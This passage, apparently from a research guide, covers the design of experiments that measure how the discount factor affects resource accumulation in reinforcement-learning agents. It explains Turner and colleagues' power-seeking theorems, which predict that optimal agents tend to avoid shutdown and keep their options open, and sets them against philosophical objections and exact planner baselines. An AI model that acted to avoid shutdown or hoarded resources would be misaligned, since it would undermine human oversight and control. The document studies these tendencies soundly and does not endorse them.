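| 0.95 | 0.08 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 19 | 49 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 23 | 499 |
| 1 | 1 | 24 | no limit |

Between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 the effective horizon grows tenfold, but the optimal purchase in the short episode rises by only four machines. The episode's length limits the purchase, but an experimenter who saw the curve of stock against effective horizon level off might conclude that the agents' appetite for machines had a natural limit. Wan and colleagues similarly note that finite episodes can mask the difficulties that algorithms have with large discount factors during training.

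### The discount factor in policy-gradient methods

Even with the episodes set up correctly, a policy-gradient method may not follow the objective defined by the discount factor γ in the script. For the discounted objective, the correct adjustment to the network uses γ in two places. First, it discounts the rewards that follow an action, counting from the moment of the action. Second, it multiplies the whole adjustment for an action taken t steps into the episode by γᵗ, because the rewards that follow are already at least t steps from the start. At γ = 0.9, an adjustment 50 steps in should have about half a per cent of the weight of one at the start.

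Programmers usually leave out the outer factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO). None applied the outer factor explicitly, and only one of the accompanying papers pointed this out. Nota and Thomas also proved that, without this factor, the basic update need not be the gradient of any function, so in general we can't interpret it as gradient ascent on some other objective. The proof doesn't apply directly to each of the full algorithms, because they include other modifications.

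In one of their examples, the agent makes two choices that matter, and a single parameter sets the probability of choosing option A both times. On the first choice, A gains 1 unit and B loses 1. On the second, A loses 2 units immediately but leads to a gain of 100, while B gains 2 and leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing A is best both for a completely short-sighted agent, which cares only about the first reward, and for a far-sighted one. But with γ = 0 and no outer factor, the update counts the immediate rewards of both choices equally. The second choice therefore pulls the policy towards B twice as strongly as the first pulls it towards A, and the policy converges on always choosing B, the worst possible policy at either horizon.

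The example works because one parameter controls two situations. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for every state, adjusting it in one state doesn't affect the others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that such policies still converge to the best discounted value without the outer factor, provided that episodes can start in any state and the updates are exact. For other policies, they show that the error in the update direction is at most proportional to 1−γ under some standard conditions. In their experiments with neural networks, the corrected and uncorrected versions generally behaved more alike as γ approached 1.

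The mismatch is inconvenient for a sweep because it tends to be largest at the short-horizon end, where an experimenter expects the agents to ignore distant benefits. It could make these agents gather too much or too little, depending on how training on late steps changes the network's behavior in early ones.

Restoring the missing factor doesn't always produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a corrected version on 12 combinations of simulated robot and discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better in eight of them, even when scored by discounted return. They attribute this mainly to the network learning useful features from late steps. When they reversed the sign of the reward late in the episode, once its weight had fallen below 0.05, the corrected version did better by a large margin in 10 of 12 cases. A resource that is helpful early and a burden later could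 create a similar conflict between early and late rewards.

With the correction, a network also gets very little training on late steps, so the stock it holds at step 200 may reflect what it learned about much earlier states. Starting training episodes from a wide range of times and stock levels would help by giving those states more weight. The corrected and uncorrected versions are also worth running side by side at the lowest discount factors. Another setting to hold fixed is the decay parameter in generalised advantage estimation, a common way of estimating how much better an action was than average. Zhang and colleagues left this technique out of their experiments because its parameter plays a role similar to γ's.

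### A short-sighted agent that cooperates with its future self

At γ = 0, an agent's objective includes only its immediate reward, which might suggest that this end of a sweep is safe. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test of whether supposedly short-sighted ("myopic") agents behave that way. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't observe.

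| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a unit more immediate reward than cooperating, whatever happened before. But cooperating raises the next step's reward by one unit. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The discounted gain from cooperating is γ − 0.5, so defecting is optimal below γ = 0.5 and cooperating is optimal above it. At γ = 0, an agent passes the test if it learns to defect.

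Krueger and colleagues first used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, to train a policy with a single parameter, the probability of defecting. At γ = 0, the policy almost always learned to defect. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. The learners still had γ = 0 but now often cooperated, particularly in large populations with frequent copying.

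One explanation is that selection works over a longer period than the learners do. If an experimenter compares learners after several steps, those that cooperated earlier are better placed to score well. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying procedure with a second REINFORCE learner that maximised total reward over an interval. This learner also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

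Population-based training produced cooperation even when copying took place after every step, so there must be another cause. A learner that has just cooperated benefits from that action on the next step, and it is likely to be a cooperator. If it switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 from the next step on, which puts it among the worst performers and makes it likely to be replaced. Selection therefore favors cooperators without taking future rewards into account.

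The same correlation can mislead an agent that trains alone. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate, with γ = 0 and 10 per cent random exploration. In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, and this persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. Its cooperative actions mostly followed cooperation and its defections mostly followed defection, so the average rewards overstated the value of cooperating. The agents in these runs started with one artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting, and without it they always learned to defect.

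The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, and gains no advantage over it. This reduced cooperation to near its original level in most settings, and all 30 Q-learning runs passed. Cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time with a population of only ten learners and copying after every step. Context swapping also failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, where the copies of the environment diverged.

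So γ = 0 does not guarantee a short-sighted policy. The test is deliberately tiny, and the agent can't observe its previous action, whereas a well-designed accumulation experiment would let the agent observe its resource stock. But almost every experiment involves some kind of selection. Someone who trains 20 agents at γ = 0.5 and keeps the ones with the highest total reward over the whole episode is selecting for the long-run benefits that the discount factor was supposed to remove. Tuning a learning rate by the same score could have a similar effect. To avoid this, the experimenter can choose settings and agents by their discounted return at the γ used in training, or keep every agent.

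Experimenters can also measure the horizon directly by including a choice unrelated to the resource. For example, an agent could sometimes choose between 1 unit of reward now and 2 units 23 steps later. The larger reward is better only if γ exceeds about 0.97, so agents trained at 0.95 and 0.99 should choose differently. The choice has to appear in training, and early enough in the episode for the delayed reward to arrive. If both agents take the immediate reward, the one trained at 0.99 either hasn't learned the task or isn't acting on its nominal discount factor. In both cases, its stock of machines is weak evidence about the effect of a longer horizon.

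## Environments in which the power-seeking theorems apply

Once a sweep changes how far ahead the agents look, the next choice is the environment. Many environments lack the symmetries that the theorems of Turner and colleagues require, and in the workshop the theorems give no reason to expect gathering.

### Power as a measure of options

Turner and colleagues measure how useful a state is by averaging over many reward functions. For each one, they take the value of the best policy from that state and leave out the reward for already being there. They then rescale the result so that a long horizon doesn't inflate it. They write the average in capitals, as POWER, to separate it from the everyday word:

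POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × (average optimal value from s − average reward at s)

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state from which the agent has no choices then has a POWER of 0.5 at every discount factor. A state in which an agent can remain indefinitely is called a 1-cycle. A state from which the agent can step directly into any of n 1-cycles has a POWER of n/(n+1), which is the average value of the largest of n such rewards.

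We can apply this to the workshop by capping it at 49 machines and replacing its prices and incomes with a random reward for each number of machines. The agent can't sell machines, so every purchase removes options. From an empty workshop, it can go straight to any number from 0 to 49 and stay there, so the POWER of that state is 50/51, or about 0.98, the highest value any state in an environment of this size can have. With 49 machines, the agent can only stay where it is, so the POWER of that state is 0.5.

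Under these random rewards, the best plan at every discount factor above zero is to go directly to the best number of machines, which averages 24.5. The rise from 0 to 49 machines in the original workshop therefore comes entirely from its particular reward function, in which costs come first and income later. This is an ordinary investment effect that the theorems do not cover.

### What the theorems prove

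The first main result, Proposition 6.9, compares two actions at a fork. If everything the agent could do after the first action has an exact counterpart after the second, then the second action tends to be optimal at every discount factor. For this to hold, some way of swapping pairs of state labels must turn every pattern of visits available after the first action into one available after the second. Timing is part of the pattern, so a 1-cycle one step away doesn't match a 1-cycle two steps away. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states beyond the fork.

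Theorem 6.13 concerns policies that maximise the average reward per step over an endless run, so timing and brief events don't affect the comparison. The average depends only on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state, called a recurrent state distribution. The simplest example is remaining in a 1-cycle. If one set of these distributions contains a relabelled copy of another, average-reward policies tend to end up in the larger set, provided that any remaining distributions involve entirely different states.

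Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single 1-cycle. When at least one other 1-cycle is available, average-reward policies tend not to end up in any particular one. The claim that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down comes from this result, since researchers usually model shutdown as a 1-cycle. In a December 2020 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues work through a small textbook environment with 11 states, all 1-cycles. With independent random rewards, ten-elevenths of reward functions make it optimal to avoid the shutdown state when γ is close enough to 1.

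The corollary also applies to the fullest possible storehouse if that state is a single 1-cycle. In the capped workshop with random rewards, holding exactly 49 machines is best for only one reward function in 50.

### Why one reward function is not enough

"Tends to" refers to a count over every possible way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. The theorems show that, for any reward function, the action with more options is better than the other action in at least as many shuffled versions as it is worse. They do not predict which action is better in any single version, so an experiment has to sample or permute reward functions to test them.

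For example, suppose an agent can go left or right from the start of a five-state environment. Going left leads to a 1-cycle. Going right leads to a hub, where the agent spends one step before choosing between two other 1-cycles. The rewards 1, 0.99, 0.97, 0.6 and 0 can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. Only the best 1-cycle matters for average reward, and two of the three are on the right, so going right is optimal in 80 assignments and going left in 40, as Theorem 6.13 requires.

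At γ = 0.5 the result reverses, and left wins 70 to 50. Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover this fork, because an agent can settle after one step only by going left. If the agent may also stay at the hub indefinitely, the hub becomes a 1-cycle one step away and the proposition applies. The count at γ = 0.5 is then 60 to 60, which is consistent with the proposition because it implies only that right will not lose.

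Both theorems therefore establish an inequality, which doesn't imply that the larger set's lead grows with γ. Suppose each reward function gives 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. In the original fork, going right is better when the reward is at the hub or in either of the 1-cycles beyond it, and going left is better when the reward is in the left 1-cycle. The two tie when the reward is at the start. The count is three to one at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, so a sweep over these reward functions should produce a flat line.

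The tendency can even rise and then fall as γ increases. In another environment from the December 2020 version, two routes are equally likely to be optimal under uniform random rewards. When Turner and colleagues make high rewards more common than low ones, one route is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which is 0.5 at γ = 0, rises to about 0.54 at γ = 0.5, and returns to 0.5 as γ approaches 1.

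### A fork with a known slope

In the five-state fork, independent uniform rewards do produce a tendency that rises with γ, and we can calculate it exactly. Let L be the reward in the left 1-cycle, H the reward at the hub, and M the larger of the two rewards beyond the hub. Both routes share the reward at the start, so we can ignore it. An agent that goes left receives L on every later step. An agent that goes right receives H once and then M on every step. After multiplying both values by (1−γ)/γ, the comparison is

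left: L
right: (1−γ)H + γM

The right-hand value always lies between 0 and 1. Since L is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the probability that it falls below some number x is just x. The probability that right is optimal is therefore the average of the right-hand value. H averages 1/2, and M, the larger of two uniform numbers, averages 2/3:

P(right) = (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = (3+γ)/6

This rises from 1/2 near γ = 0, where the agent compares only L with H, to 2/3 as γ approaches 1, where it compares L with the better of two alternatives.

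If the agent can stay at the hub, it still receives H on the first step, but from then on it can collect the best of three rewards. The largest of three uniform numbers averages 3/4, so the formula becomes (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or (2+γ)/4, which rises from 1/2 at γ = 0 to 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

The same argument covers longer delays. If going right means passing through k temporary states before reaching n 1-cycles, then

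P(right) = (1−γᵏ)/2 + γᵏ × n/(n+1)

The table compares the two forks with a longer one, in which the agent must save for ten steps before it can choose among nine 1-cycles.

| Discount factor | Right optimal, hub is temporary | Right optimal, agent may stay at hub | Right optimal, ten steps of saving and nine 1-cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 52.3% |
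| 0.9 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 63.9% |
| 0.95 | 65.8% | 73.8% | 73.9% |
| 0.99 | 66.5% | 74.8% | 86.2% |

The horizon matters because of the delay. In the first fork, the predicted change over the whole sweep is only about 8 percentage points, which would be too small to detect easily with a few dozen reward functions. In the third, it is about 36 points. If all the 1-cycles were one step from the start, each would be equally likely to be best at every discount factor, and the curve would be flat no matter how many there were. An experimenter can therefore design environments where the predicted curve is steep, shallow or flat, and test whether trained agents follow it.

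### When more options do not win

A longer delay can also make the position with more options worse. In an example from the December 2020 version, an agent in the first state waits one step and then chooses among three 1-cycles, while an agent in the second state chooses between two immediately. With uniform rewards, the first state's POWER is 1/2 + γ/4 and the second's is 2/3 at every discount factor, so the first is better on average only when γ exceeds 2/3. Its POWER is 0.625 at γ = 0.5 and 0.725 at γ = 0.9. In a sweep confined to short horizons, agents would therefore do better on average by avoiding the state with more eventual options.

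In a second example, the state with higher POWER is usually the wrong one to choose. Going right leaves the agent with one more choice to make and going up leaves it with none, so going right leads to more POWER at every discount factor above zero. But when high rewards are more common than low ones, Turner and colleagues calculate that going up is optimal with a probability of about 0.91 at γ = 0.12. The probability of being optimal depends only on how often a route is best, while POWER averages over how good the best policies are, so a route that is often better by small margins can still lead to less POWER.

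At long horizons too, an action that leads to more POWER can be optimal for fewer reward functions. In an example from an appendix to the paper's final version, going north keeps three final states within reach and going north-east keeps only two. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, north leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the best final state is usually one of the two to the north-east, and going north first would be a detour. To predict where optimal agents will go, an experimenter should therefore count the final states for which each action is the right first move. Counting all the final states that remain reachable can give the opposite answer.

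### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli extend the results from policies that are optimal for a known reward function to other decision procedures, relying on a property they call retargetability. Their first example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: dying to a ghost, eating an apple or eating a cherry. Suppose the settings are the utilities of these endings. Whenever death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the apple's or the cherry's makes the player choose survival, so each setting that leads to death is paired with two different settings that lead to survival.

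A procedure is n-fold retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if n different permutations of its settings each turn a choice of the first set into a choice of the second, and no two of the resulting settings coincide. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many permuted settings then favour the second set as favour the first. The procedure can be a perfect planner or a simple learner that tries actions at random and then exploits what it has found. A procedure that always makes the same choice isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

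Whether the theorems apply to a training algorithm depends partly on how well it explores. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with traps, treasure and very infrequent rewards. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room. Moving the reward to another room can't change that, because the agent never encounters the reward. If an algorithm explores the level thoroughly, changing the reward can redirect it from one room to another. An experimenter can therefore check a flat sweep before interpreting it by swapping the rewards of the "gather" and "don't gather" outcomes and retraining. If the agent's choice doesn't change, it may never have found the alternative.

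The bound from Krakovna and Kramar also relies on retargetability. It states that at least n/(n+1) of training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of states that the agent can revisit often enough. The proof swaps rewards. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, it must assign shutdown a higher reward than any of these n states, because the agent receives shutdown's reward only once. Swapping that reward with the reward of one of the n states lets the agent collect the larger reward repeatedly, so continuing becomes better. The agent never saw any of these states in training, so the swap leaves its training behaviour just as optimal.

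How many states qualify depends on their distance as well as on γ. For a 1-cycle j steps away to qualify, its total discounted visits, γʲ⁻¹/(1−γ), must exceed one. Suppose the new region has nine 1-cycles, one at each distance from one to nine steps. At γ = 0.5 only the nearest qualifies, and the guaranteed share of goals that avoid shutdown is a half. At γ = 0.75 five qualify and the share is five-sixths. At γ = 0.9 all nine qualify and the share is nine-tenths, so raising γ further has no effect.

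This is the closest the theorems come to predicting a horizon effect in trained agents, but it is an effect on a lower bound. The actual share could already be high at γ = 0.5 and stay there while the bound rises beneath it. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- Training gives the agent a goal that works like a reward function, and the agent acts optimally on it.
- Training picks this goal at random from all those that fit the agent's training behaviour.
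- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high enough for at least one revisitable state to qualify.
- From the new situation, the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training.

A sweep can satisfy the last four conditions by design. The final one requires a separate test region, because rerunning the agent in its training environment would violate it. The first two are claims about what training does, and the second looks doubtful for neural networks, which usually treat similar-looking states alike. If every door in the test region resembles a door that led to reward in training, the network won't assign rewards to the test doors as if at random.

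### Building a suitable environment

For an environment to fall within the scope of the theorems about optimal policies, it should meet five conditions:

- **It is finite.** The stock needs a cap, as in the 49-machine workshop.
- **The agent observes the full state.** Turner and colleagues think their conclusions will extend to partly observed environments, but they haven't proved it.
- **Reward depends on the state alone.** A price paid at the moment of purchase depends on the action. The designer can remove it or make "has just bought" part of the next state.
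- **Forks are irreversible.** If two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by less than (1−γ)/γ. That limit is about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If the agent could freely buy and resell, large and small stocks would therefore be almost equally powerful at long horizons, which is where a sweep looks for the largest effect.
- **The branches match.** For Proposition 6.9, the larger branch must contain a copy of the smaller one, including its timing. For Theorem 6.13 it is enough that the long-run patterns match.

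None of these conditions involves resources. A stock of resources matters to the theorems only if holding more of it lets the agent reach more states, so the designer has to build in that link. In a simple depot environment, for example, the agent starts with nothing and faces one open door. On each step it either leaves permanently through an open door or picks up a unit of stock, to a maximum of three. Each unit opens two more doors, and each door leads to a separate 1-cycle. The first door closes as soon as the agent picks up any stock, which makes the first choice an irreversible fork.

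Six of the seven doors require stock, so by Theorem 6.13, average-reward policies tend to gather. With independent uniform rewards, picking up the first unit is optimal for about half of all reward functions when γ is close to 0, and for six-sevenths as γ approaches 1. If the agent can also wait indefinitely after picking up its first unit, Proposition 6.9 applies, and gathering tends to be optimal at every discount factor.

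A useful control is a depot in which the agent starts with seven open doors and loses two with each unit of stock it picks up. Optimal policies then tend to leave early. If an agent gathers stock in both depots, the cause is something other than the number of options, such as habit or a failure to explore.

Some environments lack the asymmetry the theorems require. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of ten steps, and each action leads to a state it could not have reached any other way. The states form a uniformly branching tree with 1,024 end states, 512 of them reachable after each first action. The two halves are exact copies, so each first action is optimal for half of all reward functions whatever the discount factor. Both halves also have the same POWER by Turner and colleagues' measure.

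A designer can create such a tree by accident by adding a complete log of the agent's actions to the state, because no two histories then lead to the same state. If the log keeps recording button presses after shutdown, an agent that has been shut down has as many distinct futures as one still running. Shuffling rewards over these logged states then removes any tendency to survive or gather. The designer can fix this by making reward depend only on features such as stock and location, and shuffling the rewards among those. All histories that end with the same stock in the same place then receive the same reward, and the asymmetry between branches returns. A visible step counter causes a milder version of the problem because staying put becomes a series of new states and the doors no longer lead to 1-cycles, so an endless task without a clock fits the theorems better.

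### Objections from philosophers

Thorstad's first of three objections is to the conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad thinks the step from keeping options open to taking resources is barely argued, and that the step to disempowering humanity is an even bigger leap. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering humans could close off options, for instance by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

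The capped workshop supports this objection, since gathering there reduces an agent's options. The depot answers it only in part. The conjecture follows from the theorem there, but the depot is a single artificial environment, designed so that stock gives the agent more options. Whether money or computing power works the same way in the real world is an empirical question. It seems plausible for small amounts, but less so for amounts large enough that other people would fight over them.

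The second objection is to the claim that shutdown is unattractive because it is a single 1-cycle. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. Or they could say that a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same. In that case the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

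The same trick works on the five-state fork. If we replace the left 1-cycle with four connected states, any of which the agent can stay in, four of the six 1-cycles are now on the left. The limiting probability that right is optimal falls from two-thirds to one-third, although nothing on the right has changed. This is a serious problem for general claims about AI, because nobody knows the correct way to divide the world into states. It is less of a problem for a sweep, because the experimenter gives each state its own reward, which makes the count correct by construction. Adding a Dreamland then becomes another way to check whether trained agents respond to the number of options. But the sweep can't justify the choice of states for any other environment.

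Thorstad's third objection is that permutations don't explain behaviour. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped. It doesn't follow that this person could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it hardly makes crime more likely. Similarly, we can learn little about an agent whose values came from careful training by counting the reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown.

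Turner and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that designers try to specify good reward functions, so we have more information than the theorems use. Krakovna and Kramar's result partly answers it by counting only goals that fit the agent's training. But the result assumes a random choice among those goals, which is the kind of assumption that Thorstad rejects. In a sweep over permuted rewards, the experimenter does draw the rewards at random, so the counts are real probabilities. They describe optimal policies for those rewards and don't show which goals a language model trained on human text would have.

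Tarsney criticizes the theorems for assuming too much about the environment and about goals, which they treat as a discounted sum of rewards over time. Tarsney instead models an agent moving through a finite decision tree, with any utilities over the final outcomes. In this framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney shows, without using a discount factor, that an agent with randomly generated utilities is more likely to choose one option over another if the first offers everything the second does and more.

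Many options still can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine at a probability of 1/9 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first option, while an agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers the second, since 1/4 is better than 1/9. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which kind of utilities is more common, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can avoid this.

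Changing the reward distribution had a similar effect in Turner and colleagues' own examples, so results from a sweep that draws all its rewards from a uniform distribution may not generalise even to other rewards in the same environment. Repeating the sweep with mostly high rewards and again with mostly low rewards would show how much the results depend on the distribution.

Tarsney expects the link between goals and power to be most predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. The link may predict little in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. Small test environments are closer to the first case. An agent that fills its stock in the depot can go through any door still open, and nobody competes with it for the units. A strong horizon effect there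 would therefore be weaker evidence about agents that must compete for resources.

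## The planner baseline: how much accumulation is optimal at each horizon

The power-seeking theorems show at most which way optimal agents tend to go. To measure excess stock, an experimenter needs to know the optimal amount at each discount factor, which a planner can compute if the environment is small enough.

### A saving problem with a known answer

One version of the growth model, economists' standard model of accumulation, has an exact solution that we can check a planner against. An agent starts each season with a stock of grain, k, and plants all of it. Planting uses up the seed, which economists call full depreciation. The harvest is k^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so doubling the planting less than doubles the harvest. The agent eats part of the harvest and saves the rest as next season's stock. The reward is the natural logarithm of the amount eaten, so an extra unit of grain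 adds less reward the more the agent is already eating that season.

The optimal policy is to save a share αγ of every harvest, whatever the size of the stock. If an agent always saves a share s, its stock k settles at the level where k = s × k^α. With α = 0.5, that level is s².

| Discount factor | Optimal saving share | Stock at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.2025 |
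| 0.99 | 49.5% | 0.2450 |

The optimal stock almost quadruples over the sweep, but most of the rise comes before γ = 0.9. Between 0.9 and 0.99 it grows by only 21 per cent, and it can never exceed 0.25. In the workshop, the same increase in γ raised the optimal number of machines from 4 to 49. Because the curve differs between environments, each needs its own baseline to subtract.

### Value iteration and backward induction

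In the growth model, value iteration starts by giving every stock level a value of zero. On each pass, the planner finds the amount to save from each stock level that gives the best total of immediate reward and discounted future value. The nth pass computes

Vₙ(k) = max over k′ of [ log(k^α − k′) + γ Vₙ₋₁(k′) ], with V₀ = 0

where k′ is the amount saved. QuantEcon's *Optimal Growth I*, an online economics lecture, gives the version with random harvests, in which the last term becomes an average over the possible outcomes.

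On the first pass the future has no value, so the best choice is to eat everything. On the second pass it has some value, and at γ = 0.9 the best share to save is 31 per cent. The next four passes give 39.5, 42.6, 44.0 and 44.5 per cent, approaching the exact answer of 45 per cent.

These intermediate answers also solve episodes of fixed length. An agent with one season left should eat everything, an agent with two left should save 31 per cent, and so on. In backward induction, the planner does this calculation from the final step back to the first and keeps the decision rule from every pass, one for each number of steps remaining. For an endless task, the experimenter keeps only the rule from the last pass.

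The difference affects when to measure the stock. Suppose an agent starts a ten-season episode at γ = 0.9 with a stock of 0.2025. Under the optimal policy it has about 0.20 after five seasons, 0.17 after eight, 0.13 after nine and nothing at the end. A sweep that recorded only the final stock would have an optimal baseline of zero at every discount factor.

A computer can't consider every possible stock level, so the planner usually chooses from a grid of them. In a programming notebook, Oyama solves a growth model of this kind with a default grid of 1,500 stock levels up to a maximum of 2. That spacing, just over 0.001, is fine enough to separate the optimal stocks in the table, but a spacing of 0.1 would not reliably separate 0.2025 from 0.2450. The simplest check is to halve the spacing and see whether the answer changes.

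Stopping too early is a more serious risk in a horizon sweep because it biases the baseline most at long horizons. In the workshop at γ = 0.99, stopping the planner after 100 passes would give a baseline of 31 machines instead of 49, so an agent that had learned perfectly would appear to have 18 too many. Many programs stop when the values change by less than some tolerance between passes, but the remaining error can be as large as γ/(1−γ) times the last change. If the last change was 0.001, the values could be wrong by 0.001 at γ = 0.5 and by about 0.1 at γ = 0.99. The tolerance should therefore shrink in proportion to 1−γ.

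### Reading off the optimal stock

The planner outputs a policy, which the experimenter still has to run. The run should start from the same state as the trained agent's and use the same measurement, such as the stock after 200 steps or the average stock over the episode. Any random events should also be the same for both policies. Otherwise, lucky harvests could be mistaken for a difference in policy.

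Sometimes several policies are optimal but hold different stocks. In the workshop at γ = 0.8, the first machine's discounted income is 4 units and the second's is 2, exactly its price, so owning one machine is as good as owning two. Which number a planner returns depends on an arbitrary implementation detail, such as whether "buy" comes before "wait" in its list of actions.

The remedy is to report the smallest and largest optimal stocks. In every state, the experimenter marks each action whose value equals the highest, allowing for rounding error. Any policy that uses only marked actions is optimal. The experimenter then replaces the reward with the measured stock and runs the planner twice more with only these actions available. One run maximises the stock and the other minimises it. In the workshop at γ = 0.8, the optimal stock ranges from one to two machines.

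### How much hoarding a good score allows

Even without an exact tie, policies with very different stocks can earn nearly the same reward. The workshop agent with 70 machines lost only about 2 per cent of the best attainable value, and the growth model shows why a large excess can cost so little. If an agent always saves a share s, its value, multiplied by 1−γ, is

log(1−s) + [αγ/(1−αγ)] × log s + a term that doesn't depend on s

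As the agent saves more, the first part falls because the agent eats less of each harvest, and the second part rises because future harvests are larger. Their sum is greatest at s = αγ but is nearly flat around that point.

With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the two parts add up to −1.251 when the agent saves the optimal 45 per cent and −1.288 when it saves 55 per cent. The difference is equivalent to consuming about 3.6 per cent less in every season, but the stock settles at 0.3025 instead of 0.2025, 49 per cent higher. An agent that saves 50 per cent loses the equivalent of only 0.9 per cent of consumption and ends up with a stock 23 per cent above the optimum.

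Once their stocks have settled, the agents that save 45 and 55 per cent eat the same amount, 0.2475 per season, so an experimenter who compared their rewards late in a run would find no difference. The whole loss comes earlier, while the agent that saves 55 per cent is building up its larger stock. An agent can therefore hoard markedly and still earn near-optimal reward, so a good score is no substitute for comparing stocks directly.

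Trained agents show the same pattern. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares value iteration with two learning algorithms, including PPO, on a richer growth model in which productivity fluctuates and capital lasts for several periods. Over ten training runs, PPO earned an average return of 45.82, against 45.86 for the planner, a difference well within the noise. But its consumption choices were typically off by about 0.09, or 7 per cent of the steady-state level. The survey measured that error on randomly drawn states, some of which the agent may rarely visit, and doesn't separate saving too much from saving too little. The planner was also faster, taking 14 seconds against PPO's 33 seconds per run.

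### The largest stock within a given loss

We can ask the same question of any finite environment: what is the largest stock a policy can hold if it may lose no more than some fraction ε of the optimal value? The answer comes from a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. Its unknowns are the discounted visits x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit t steps from the start counting as γᵗ. The program is

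maximise (1−γ) × Σ x(s, a) × stock(s)

subject to

- Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a) ≥ optimal value − allowed loss
- for every state, discounted visits = the chance of starting there + γ × discounted visits that lead there
- no x(s, a) is negative

The second condition ensures that some policy could produce these visits. The experimenter recovers the policy by dividing the visits to each action by the total visits to its state. The policy may need to choose at random, but in at most one state.

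We can solve the workshop case by hand. At γ = 0.99, every machine after the 49th loses a little more than the one before. Buying a surplus machine later reduces the loss and the discounted ownership time by the same factor, so timing doesn't help. The agent should start with the machines that lose the least and stop when it has used up its allowance. A fraction in the table below means that the agent buys the last machine with that probability.

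| Discount factor | Optimal machines | Most machines for a 1% loss | Most machines for a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 10.9 | 13.7 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 63.2 | 84.3 |

Suppose training leaves every agent 5 per cent short of the optimum, entirely because of surplus machines. The excess then grows from 0.1 machines (10 per cent of the optimal number) at γ = 0.75 to 35 machines (72 per cent) at γ = 0.99, although the agents are equally well trained by this measure. In the growth model, by contrast, an agent with a fixed saving share can hold 49 per cent more than the optimum at γ = 0.5 for a loss worth 1 per cent of consumption, but only 21 per cent more at γ = 0.99. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a given loss allows the same excess at every horizon, or that the excess always changes in the same direction as the horizon lengthens.

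Setting the allowance as a percentage of the optimal value doesn't always work. In the workshop at γ = 0.5, the best policy buys nothing and earns nothing, so an allowance of 5 per cent is zero. With logarithmic rewards, adding a constant to every reward changes the percentage without changing any policy. Normalised regret avoids both problems as long as a random policy does worse than the optimum.

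The program also needs the stock and the reward to be discounted in the same way, because both are calculated from the same set of visits. Discounting only the reward can also hide hoarding. Suppose an agent in the growth model at γ = 0.9 saves the optimal 45 per cent for 50 seasons and 90 per cent from then on. The change comes so late that the loss is only about 0.6 per cent of consumption in present terms, but the stock eventually settles at four times the optimum. If the experimenter discounts the reward but not the stock, and measures the stock after 200 steps, almost any amount of hoarding will appear compatible with a near-optimal score. It helps to report the trained agent's discounted average stock as well as its final stock.

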